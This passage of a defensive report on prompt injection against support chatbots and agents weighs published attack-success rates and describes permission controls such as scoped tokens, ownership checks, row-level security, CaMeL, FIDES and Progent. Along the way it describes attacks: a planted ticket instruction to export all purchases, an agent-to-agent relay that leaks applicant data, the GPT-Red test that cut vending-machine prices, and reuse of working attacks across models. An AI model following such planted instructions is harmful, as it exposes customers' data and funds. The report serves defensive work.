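Anthropic's models have improved too. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a single ART attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts. In 2025, ten attempts were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

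The available comparisons of Google's models involve older versions. SecurityWeek reported that one automated attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

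Even if each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker who can keep trying becomes more likely to succeed at least once, as with the game characters' secrets. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
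| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant to attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. In OpenAI's direct tests of GPT-6 Astra, 1 in 10,000 attacks succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success. A person typing into a chat window would need weeks to make that many, but a program could do it in an afternoon if the operator did not limit its attempts.

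Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It can overstate the risk when some targets are much harder than others. In the late-2025 competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and succeeded 0.5% of the time. If they had divided their attempts evenly and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, the formula would predict at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably far harder than the average suggests. Likewise, one operator's chatbot may be almost unbreakable while another running on the same model is easy to break.

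The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers can reuse messages that work. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models. For Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker might need hundreds of attempts to find a working message, but anyone who copies it starts with a far better chance. The closest real example is the Instagram attack, in which hackers shared the steps in a video, although that attack probably did not depend on fooling the model.

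Some attacks that work on one model also work on others. The messages that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that broke the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker could therefore develop a message in private against a strong model, then use it on a company's weaker one without the company seeing the failed attempts.

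Operators can limit attempts on their own systems. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. If the fictional game suspended an account's access to the chatbot after 20 rejected tool calls, an attacker would need hundreds of accounts to make 6,900 such attempts. Attacks that use planted text are harder to count this way because they fail in other people's sessions. But the attacker has to wait for someone to open each planted message, and may never learn why it failed.

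### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and Schneier argued after the Instagram breach that nobody can block an attacker's persuasive tactics as a class. Since then, developers have blocked some classes of attack quite effectively, including attacks that use text imitating the model's own reasoning. According to OpenAI, these attacks could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the training behind this improvement did not make its models less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

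These results weaken Schneier's argument more than David C's. Training against one class of attack can make the whole class much less useful, even if an attacker can vary the wording endlessly. But David C's standard is the complete protection that programmers have against SQL injection, and a low failure rate can't guarantee that because nobody can test every possible message. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

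But an operator may not need a guarantee. Companies already accept that human support staff sometimes make mistakes, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 attacks would be tolerable for a chatbot that can only reveal one customer's delivery date. The same rate is harder to accept for a chatbot that can export 5 million purchase histories, since one successful attack could expose them all. David C similarly says that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

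The evidence supports David C's view on whether these attacks can be eliminated, and the developers' claim of progress in resisting them. For now, the practical value of that progress depends on what else protects the data. If ordinary software ensures that customers can retrieve only their own records, a more resistant model does little more to protect other customers' records. Resistance matters more in cases like the Grok attack, which an authorisation check could not have stopped, because it is the main protection until someone restricts where the chatbot can send data.

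### From laboratory rates to live services

A success rate of 0.5% in a competition means that 0.5% of deliberate attacks worked, not that 0.5% of customers' conversations leak data. Nobody has published how many such attacks a typical support chatbot receives. TechRepublic similarly warns that OpenAI's figures do not measure the probability of a breach in a live product.

Competitors also have advantages that real attackers usually lack. In the late-2025 competition, they could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound, but only for attacks that have to work in a single turn. The bound doesn't cover someone chatting with a support bot, who can adjust to its answers over a long conversation.

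The surrounding software matters at least as much as the model. In the medical scenario, an ordinary check on the patient's number would have reduced the attackers' success rate to zero for all 22 models. A live service may have that check, or it may have a fault that makes the model irrelevant, as at McHire. A company may also run an older or cheaper model than the one in the latest system card, and its customers usually can't tell which model it uses.

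Adding defences can stop many attackers even when each defence has a weakness. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active participants and 11 challenges. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, which had simple guardrails, but only about 34% solved the last one, which combined several defences. Success averaged about 75% on challenges that required extracting data and 83% on those that required manipulating the model's output. These figures count people who eventually succeeded, so they are far higher than success rates per attempt. They may be more relevant to an operator, since about a third of participants still got through the strongest defences within ten days.

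Attacks developed in simulation can also work on real systems. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that Andon Labs had built. GPT-Red first practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then attacked the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The owner had permitted the test, and it involved orders rather than private records, but the agent evidently had authority over other customers' purchases.

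Newer competitions are moving closer to testing commercial products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, describes a three-week Gray Swan contest that pays participants for indirect prompt injections against production agents, including the software around the model. The results could show how much that software helps prevent attacks, at least in products whose makers agree to take part.

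## Limiting the chatbot to the customer's own permissions

Even the most resistant models in those tests sometimes failed, so an operator has to decide how much a manipulated model can access. In its 2026 ranking, OWASP tells designers to assume that attackers will fool the model, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

Suppose the fictional game launched the least safe version of its support chatbot. The chatbot has the tools for looking up a player, reading purchases and changing an email address, plus a fourth that runs any SQL query the model writes. All four use a service account that can read and change every record. An attacker who could make the model produce any tool call could therefore read or change all 5 million accounts.

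### A token for one player

The developers first remove the chatbot's access to the service account. When the owner of account 731 logs in, the game issues an access token that identifies the account and expires after ten minutes. The chat software attaches the token to every tool call and sends both to a "player service", ordinary software that verifies the token and queries the database. The token never enters the prompt, so nobody can get the model to reveal it.

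OWASP recommends that tools act for a specific user and have only the minimum privileges they need. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* likewise tells app makers to rely on the user's own permissions instead of an app-wide account that may have administrator powers.

The short lifetime limits the damage if the token leaks. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says long-lived keys and tokens are often the fastest way to get an agent prototype running, but warns that they often sit unprotected in settings files and logs. A ten-minute token found in a log would probably have expired already. A thief who also took a refresh token, which software exchanges for new access tokens, could keep getting access, so the game has to guard refresh tokens more closely. NIST also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession,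 a method in which a program signs each request with a private key that it never sends, so a copied token is useless without that key.

The token should identify the chatbot as well as the player. NIST argues that agents need their own identities, linked to the people they act for, because shared credentials make it hard to tell who did what. If the email address on account 731 changes, the log should record whether the player changed it on the website or the chatbot changed it for them.

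The token alone does not reduce the number of accounts the chatbot can reach. The player service might check only that the token is genuine and then run whatever the tool call requests, including a query for all 5 million purchase histories. A token usually lists scopes, the kinds of action it permits, such as reading purchases. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to other software, and its *Security Best practices* lists relying on those scopes without further authorisation checks as a common mistake.

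### An ownership check in ordinary code

The player service now has a verified account number to check requests against. When a player asks about one order, the code follows this rule:

```
player = verify(session.token).account   # from the login
order  = find_order(call.order_id)       # from the model
if order is missing or order.account != player:
    refuse
return order
```

The model has to supply the order number, because only the conversation shows which order the player means, but the code takes the player's identity from the login. If a manipulated model adds "account 732" to the tool call, the code ignores it. The code gives the same refusal for another player's order as for an order that does not exist, so an attacker cannot use the replies to find out which order numbers exist.

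The Model Context Protocol applies the same rule to handles, which are identifiers, such as a shopping cart number, that a server issues and later receives back in a tool call. Servers must not treat a handle as proof of identity. They should store each handle under the user ID from the verified token and reject it if anyone else sends it. McHire made no such check, so changing a number opened strangers' job applications.

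The permission check has to cover every request, a principle that OWASP calls "complete mediation". If the developers protect purchases but forget refunds, the refund tool exposes every player's data. The lookup tool needs an exception because players ask about each other, for example to report cheating. For other players' accounts, it should return only the profile that anyone can see in the game.

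A manipulated model can now reach the private records of only one account through the three original tools. But it can still reach the records of all 5 million accounts through the fourth, because ordinary code cannot easily check whose records a free-form query will return.

### Row-level security

The database can enforce the limit itself. In PostgreSQL, once the developers switch on row-level security for the purchases table, they can add this rule:

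```
CREATE POLICY own_purchases ON purchases
  USING (account = current_setting('app.account')::int);
```

Before each query, the player service sets `app.account` to the number from the verified token. A query to add up everyone's spending then adds up only the spending of account 731. If a programmer builds a refund tool on the same table and forgets the ownership check, the database still withholds other players' rows. PostgreSQL does not apply the rule to administrators or, by default, to the login that owns the table, so the player service has to connect with an ordinary login.

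The query tool can undermine even this, because any database user can change a setting such as `app.account`. A manipulated model could write one query that sets the number to 732 and another that reads the purchases. Unless the developers have blocked that, the model can reach all 5 million accounts instead of one. It can also read any table that the login can access and that has no rule of its own.

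### Narrow tools in place of free queries

Removing the query tool is more reliable than trying to recognise and block dangerous queries. The developers replace it with a few fixed functions, such as one that lists recent purchases and one that checks a refund. The model supplies at most an order number or a date, which the software passes to a parameterised query. The purchase function no longer accepts an account number.

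OWASP advises against open-ended tools. It also warns about tools that developers tried and abandoned but left available to the model. If the chatbot in the AppSec Labs assessment had been limited to a fixed list of customer functions, it could not have requested the administrators' export.

A manipulated model can now reach the private data of one account, and only through functions that a programmer wrote for the purpose.

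### Only the fields the answer needs

A purchase record might contain the item, date, price, transaction ID, billing address and last four digits of a payment card. The chatbot needs only the first three to explain a double charge. The function that looks up the record should return only those fields, rather than the whole record with an instruction to keep the rest private.

The player can probably see most of these details on the account page. Leaving them out of the chat protects the player if somebody else gets hold of the conversation, for instance if a vendor stores transcripts carelessly, as 302.ai did. Transaction IDs need particular care, since one was reportedly enough to take over a PlayStation account.

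The lookup tool can also leave out the free-text biography, where an attacker could plant instructions for the model. Display names are free text too, but a short length limit leaves much less room for instructions.

At this point, a fully manipulated model can read the items, dates and prices on one account, along with other players' public details. It can still change that account's email address, so the player could lose everything on it.

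### Separating reading from changing

The developers therefore make the chat token read-only. If the player wants a new email address, the chatbot can only open a request. The player service then emails the address on file with the old and new addresses, and the change takes effect once the owner confirms it on the game's website. OWASP similarly suggests that an assistant that summarises email should have read-only access, and that the user should press "send" on every draft.

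The player should not type a confirmation code into the chat, because a manipulated model could prompt for the code and use it. NIST raises a related concern that an agent could obtain passwords through elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets an agent request more information from a person. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

A fully manipulated model can now read a few fields from one account and send the account's owner unwanted confirmation requests, which the game can limit. These permissions don't prevent it from misleading the player, for example by directing them to a fake login page.

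### Recovering an account without a session

A player who has forgotten their password has no session, so the chatbot has no permissions to inherit. A stranger who knows the username could get the same help as this player. The chatbot therefore needs a separate tool with very little authority for these requests.

In the safest version, the tool takes a username and sends a reset link to the email address already on file. It has no field for an email address, so even a fully manipulated model cannot send the link anywhere else. An attacker who cannot read the owners' email cannot take over any of the 5 million accounts this way.

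Meta chose a different fix after the Instagram breach. Its tool will still accept an address but will check it against the account's existing information before starting a reset. One advantage is that a stranger who knows only the username cannot flood the owner with reset messages. However, the fix works only if the tool checks the address correctly.

Contact details on file are good evidence only if a thief has not just replaced them. The game should therefore notify the old address of any change and let its owner reverse it for, say, 30 days. A password reset should also leave two-factor authentication on, since this protection very probably kept intruders out of many Instagram accounts even after a reset. Replacing a lost second factor then becomes a separate, slower process.

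Some honest players cannot use any of this, because they registered years ago with a school email address or their old phone number now belongs to someone else. If they saved recovery codes at registration, they can use those. Otherwise, the game can accept a claim, notify every contact on file and anyone who logs in to the account, and wait seven days. The owner can cancel the claim with one click. This works well for active accounts, because a thief cannot stop the owner from seeing the notice in the game. However, the owner of a dormant account may never see it, and an honest claimant has to wait a week.

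An employee reviews the evidence during the wait. The chatbot can collect documents and explain the process, but it should not decide whether the claim is valid, because an attacker could try to manipulate it. To avoid takeovers like those on PlayStation, the game's rules should not accept as evidence anything a stranger could find in a screenshot, and a second employee should have to approve removing two-factor authentication.

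Stricter review also locks out more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people a month claim to have lost their contact details, and 200 of them are thieves. If reviewers reject 10% of the honest claims and accept 5% of the thieves' claims, 980 honest players lose their accounts and 10 thieves succeed. Stricter rules might change those rates to 20% and 1%, so that 1,960 honest players lose their accounts and 2 thieves succeed. That would lock out 980 more honest players to prevent eight thefts. These numbers are invented, but any operator faces a similar trade-off.

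A game can reduce the harm from giving an account to the wrong person by limiting what a recovered account can do. If nobody can rename the account, trade its items or spend its balance for two weeks, a thief gains less, while an honest player can still get back in and play.

### People who approve without reading

Several of these controls depend on a person confirming a change, but people often click "allow" without reading. NIST calls this problem "consent fatigue" and compares it to attacks in which thieves send login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one.

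The best way to prevent careless approvals is to ask for approval less often. If the chatbot asked before every lookup, a player with a billing problem might approve five harmless requests and then, out of habit, a sixth that changed the email address. After the repairs above, lookups need no approval because they reach only the player's own purchases. The chatbot then asks for confirmation only when a change could make the player lose the account.

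The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists human oversight that varies with risk among the most common requests in filings to NIST. NIST also mentions the "flight plan", a set of actions approved in advance. Flight plans probably suit long office tasks better than a support chat, where the player may need only one change.

Ordinary software should also write the confirmation message, because a manipulated model could describe an email change as "verifying your account". The player service should enforce the confirmation so that the chatbot can't skip it with a tool call. OWASP notes that the system carrying out the action can require the approval.

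Some players will still approve a fraudulent change, especially if the thief is talking them through it. The 30-day period for reversing an email change gives careless or deceived players a second chance, so it is useful even with a well-designed confirmation.

### What narrow access costs

If no programmer has written a tool for answering "How much have I spent on hats since 2023?", the repaired chatbot has to pass the question to an employee.

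Some reasonable requests also involve two accounts, such as a question about a gift that never arrived or a parent's question about a child's purchases. Under the ownership rule above, the chatbot would refuse to show a gift order to its recipient if the order belonged to the sender. Developers can let both parties read the record, and let parents read the purchases of linked child accounts. But attackers then have a reason to target the family link, as they reportedly did in the later wave of PlayStation takeovers.

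The problem is harder for general-purpose agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Support work is more predictable, so the game company could sort last year's tickets by subject, build tools for the common requests and leave the rest to staff. The chatbot would then be about as useful as before for most players.

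A compromise is to begin with few permissions and add more when a task needs them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) calls this "step-up authorization". The server refuses a request and names the missing permission, and the client software can then request a new token that includes it. The new request should also include the permissions the client already had, so a token can become broader during a long task. This is another reason for the game to keep permission to change the email address out of the chat token.

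Giving a chatbot its user's permissions protects little data when the user is an employee. Employees may view any account, so instructions hidden in a ticket could again give the chatbot's attacker access to all 5 million accounts. The chatbot's token should instead cover only the customer who filed the ticket. An employee investigating a group of cheaters could add other accounts one at a time.

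### How far the official guidance goes

Authorisation is optional in both the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the July 2026 revision. A company can therefore connect a chatbot to a customer database through the protocol without any of these checks and still comply with the standard.

In implementations that do use authorisation, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the user's token on to another service. If the game's tool server needs data from a separate payments service, it must get a second token. Using a service account for that step would bring back the original problem, so the second token should still identify account 731. NIST mentions a specification,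 Transaction Tokens, meant to carry this kind of information from one service to the next.

The protocol is weaker on least privilege. Clients "should" request only the permissions they need, but if the server does not specify which those are, they request every permission it lists. A server that lists all its permissions will therefore tend to receive broad tokens. The rules also require servers to keep data from unauthorised parties, but each operator has to decide who may see which record. A server can comply with the token rules without checking that a record belongs to the customer requesting it.

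NIST has finished some of its work. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Its project on agents is at an earlier stage. The February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments in November and offered a summary of the responses, but not the planned practice guide. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

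The project will focus first on agents that companies use internally and may cover public-facing ones later. NIST considers consumer services harder because customers can give their own AI agents a password, and the company may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The fictional game's ownership check would still limit such an agent to one account, but the game would log everything the agent did as the player's own actions.

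### Evidence of adoption and effect

By early December 2026, no prominent source had measured how many support chatbots run with the customer's own permissions. OWASP's 2026 ranking draws on 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Citadelo. Because these incidents are all failures, nobody can use them to calculate how much safer chatbots with controls are without also knowing how many chatbots were in use and which controls they had.

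The most direct evidence that limiting a chatbot to the customer's own permissions has an effect is still the 2023 laboratory test by Pedro and colleagues. Four defences together stopped every attack in that test, and one of them limited queries to the current user's rows. The test used a single application, so it shows that such controls can work but does not show how often companies set them up correctly.

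An operator can test whether its system limits the chatbot to the customer's own permissions without involving the model. A tester logs in to one test account and sends every tool call directly to the player service, using order numbers that belong to a second test account. If a reply contains the second account's data, a permission check is missing. The test doesn't require wording that tricks the model, and it gives the same result each time, so the operator can run it automatically whenever somebody adds a tool.

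## CaMeL, FIDES and Progent: enforcing permissions outside the model

Many support chatbots serve one player at a time and need only a token for that player's account. But an employee investigating a group of cheaters needs an agent that can read several accounts, and that agent also reads tickets written by strangers. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, all published in 2025, are systems for agents like this. They assume that an attacker may fool the model, so they use ordinary software to decide which of its tool calls may run.

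### Simpler designs for simpler chatbots

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list |
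| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
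| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the lookup made before the deletion |

In the paper's example, a furniture shop runs a customer-service chatbot. The main danger is the customer's message, because the shop writes the documents the chatbot consults. A classifier that rejects off-topic messages is a weak defence, since an attacker can put a question about a sofa and a forbidden request in the same message.

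An action selector is stronger because even a manipulative message can only trigger something the shop has approved. Software compares the message with a list of approved requests and runs one only if the match is close enough. McHire's chatbot, Olivia, seemed to work in a similar way, and Carroll and Curry could not manipulate it. However, a chatbot built this way also turns away honest requests that nobody foresaw.

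Context minimisation helps when the model has to turn a lookup result into a readable answer. A customer might paste in an attacker's message that tells the chatbot to put order details into a web link. The software deletes that message after the lookup, so the model no longer has the instruction when it writes the reply.

The paper's design for a database agent that serves analysts keeps query results away from the model. The model therefore can't check whether the results answer the question, so the analyst has to. The analysis code should also run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few connections to other systems, although the sandbox doesn't limit what a query returns.

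Neither of these designs suits an agent that has to read a ticket and act on its contents.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM design, which *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed for assistants with access to private data. A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a reading model without tools processes untrusted text. The planning model never reads the reading model's answers and refers to them only by labels such as `$summary1`.

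Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the reading model return a different address. The planning model then follows the correct plan but sends the document to that address.

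CaMeL tracks where data comes from. The planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter (software that runs a program step by step) carries it out. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter tags every value with its sources and who may read it. If the program computes one value from another, the new value inherits the first one's tags.

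Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule, which is a short Python function. The rule receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

### A hidden instruction in a support ticket

Suppose the owner of account 732 in the fictional game files ticket 4107 to ask for a receipt. The ticket gives order number 90210, which belongs to account 731, and contains a hidden instruction to export every player's purchases. An employee asks the agent to send the author of the ticket the receipt they want. The planning model receives only the employee's request and writes:

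```
ticket  = read_ticket(4107)
order   = ask_reading_model("Which order is this about?", ticket.text, int)
receipt = get_receipt(order)
send_email(to=ticket.author_email, body=receipt)
```

The program does not export anything. The ticket can't add that step, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the ticket.

The interpreter fetches the ticket and tags its text as coming from account 732. The hidden instruction may affect the reading model's output, but the model has no tools and can return only a whole number. It returns 90210, which the interpreter tags as coming from the ticket.

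Next, the interpreter fetches the receipt using the employee's permissions, which cover every account. The tags on the receipt list its permitted readers as account 731 and the support staff. In a plain dual LLM system, the last line of the program would now send the receipt to the attacker. CaMeL first applies the operator's rule for sending email, which might be:

```
def may_send_email(to, body):
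    return owner(to) in readers(body)
```

The address belongs to account 732, which is not among the permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the email.

A different rule could have let the receipt through. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives a sample rule that allows email only to a trusted recipient. That rule protects Bob's document because the false address comes from untrusted notes, but it would not protect this receipt, because the attacker's address comes from the game's own records.

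A token limited to the ticket's author would have stopped the attack one line earlier, when the agent requested another player's receipt. It is also simpler than CaMeL and easier to test. CaMeL is more useful when an agent legitimately needs several people's records. It could also help when the data belongs to the user but the agent might send it to the wrong place, as in the attack on Grok.

### FIDES: labels for secrecy and trust

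Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES, which lets the model plan one step at a time instead of writing a complete program first (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The software gives each piece of data a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a trust label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If account 731 and the staff may read a receipt, and account 732 and the staff may read a ticket, only the staff may read a summary of both:

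{731, staff} ∩ {732, staff} = {staff}

The summary is also untrusted if either source is untrusted.

The software checks these labels before every tool call. One sample rule allows a call with real consequences, such as changing an email address, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers. The second rule would also have stopped the agent from sending the receipt to account 732.

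If the planning model read a ticket directly, the whole conversation would become untrusted, and the first rule would block every later change. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. To get information from the text, the planning model can query a separate model that has no tools and restrict the form of the answer, for example to "refund", "lost account" or "bug". An attacker might cause the wrong choice but could not use the answer to pass on an email address or a new instruction, so the operator can allow some actions that depend on the answer.

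### Progent: rules for tool calls

Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call but does not track where the arguments came from. For a refund request from account 732, a rule in its notation might be:

`allow issue_refund when { account == 732 and amount <= 20 }`

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, and rules that forbid a call override those that allow it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. Progent applies the new rules automatically if they permit no new calls, and otherwise requires approval. An attacker who fools the model that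 writes the rules still cannot expand the agent's permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

For ticket 4107, Progent would block the export because no rule allows it, but it might not stop the agent from sending the wrong receipt. The agent learns the order number only from the ticket, so the updated rules could well permit `get_receipt(90210)`. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit the tool to orders that belong to account 732.

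Progent is the easiest of the three to add to an existing product, because it sits between the agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and two other packages for building or running agents. Their tests ran real agent software on simulated mailboxes and bank accounts, so they do not show how Progent performs in a live service.

### Attack success, completed tasks and cost

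Researchers tested all three systems on AgentDojo's simulated tools and planted instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures for CaMeL. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and gave each its own copy of CaMeL.

| System | Models | Successful attacks without and with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
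| CaMeL | Average of five | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed, on a different test |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | Completion fell from 84% to 50% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models and set-ups differ.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules for tool calls, so their results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The loss of usefulness was smaller with stronger models, averaging 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early figure of 67% of AgentDojo's tasks completed with CaMeL. All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without CaMeL, so this test cannot show how much protection CaMeL adds to that model. Stronger attacks might have succeeded.

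The completion rates for FIDES are averages over AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a plain agent held to the same rules, which completed 42%. FIDES completed about two-fifths fewer tasks than an agent without any rules. With o1, a stronger model, its advantage over the plain agent with rules rose to 16%.

The FIDES researchers also used their knowledge of the attacks to set the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the rules clearly, but an operator does not know in advance where attackers will plant text. If the operator wrongly labels a display name as trusted, an instruction hidden there can reach the planning model.

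Shi and colleagues tested Progent in a harsher setting, where the system automatically approved every request for wider permissions. Attacks designed to exploit this setting raised the attack success rate only slightly. On another test, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

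The AgentDojo result is less relevant to customer databases, however. Progent's standing rules let the agent use ordinary read-only tools for every task. That is reasonable for a personal assistant reading its owner's calendar, but a support agent can do serious harm just by reading a stranger's records.

The overhead is harder to estimate. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that queries to a separate model add delay and use more tokens, but did not measure how much. Shi and colleagues do not report the overhead of having a model write and update the rules. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. An operator could reduce the overhead by using a smaller, faster model for reading, which Willison notes could run on the user's device.

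### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts work. AgentDojo therefore favours systems that fix the plan early, so Li and colleagues built 60 tasks in which the agent has to adapt to what it finds. The outside text in these tasks also includes helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying.

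CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks, and Progent's performance also dropped sharply because its rule-writing model struggled with the larger number of tools. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a competing defence by some of the same researchers, reports that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. The researchers have an interest in showing that older defences fall short, but the result fits CaMeL's design. If a ticket refers to an earlier ticket that mentions a disputed payment, the agent needs lookups the planning model could not have foreseen. A stronger model can write a program that covers more possibilities, but it still has to write the program before reading the ticket.

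A support desk can avoid part of this problem by having the agent summarise the ticket for an employee, who then makes a new request based on the summary. The employee's request gives CaMeL a trusted starting point for the next step, but involving the employee uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. They asked it to use Slack, a workplace chat service, to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

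The database agent and the coordinator safely handled the planted text as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the AgentDojo-based test worked this way.

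The researchers fixed the fault by sending instructions and data separately. The coordinator now instructs the messaging agent to send "the provided content" and passes the content in a variable that the planning model cannot read. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. The fix lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

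### Who writes the rules

CaMeL's operator needs rules for its tools and has to update those rules whenever the tools change. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The rules are also hard to reuse. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one test because rules written for a particular benchmark could not be transferred faithfully.

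Even for a simple tool, the right rule depends on the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example of a rule that allows an email if its subject and body are trusted, even if the recipient's address comes from an untrusted message. This rule may be acceptable for a meeting reminder but would be dangerous for a password-reset link.

Progent reduces this work by having a model write the rules, but the model can make mistakes. Rules written by people cut successful attacks to zero on ASB. Human approval also cut the rate to zero on AgentDojo, although Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would recognise and reject a malicious address. Only 6% of proposed rule changes needed approval, which should help a real reviewer pay attention. Willison worries more about asking ordinary users to think about such rules at all, because he finds them difficult himself after two decades in application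 security.

CaMeLoT, a successor to CaMeL, can catch some mistakes before the agent calls any tools. It converts the planning model's program into a diagram of every path the program could take, then checks those paths against the operator's rules. For example, if a rule requires an employee's approval before any refund and one path skips the approval, CaMeLoT rejects the program and gives the planning model feedback on what to fix. CaMeL's own rules apply to each tool call separately, so they cannot easily express a requirement about the whole task. But CaMeLoT checks only the rules it is given, and its simplified treatment of loops can block safe programs.

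### Harmful actions that the rules allow

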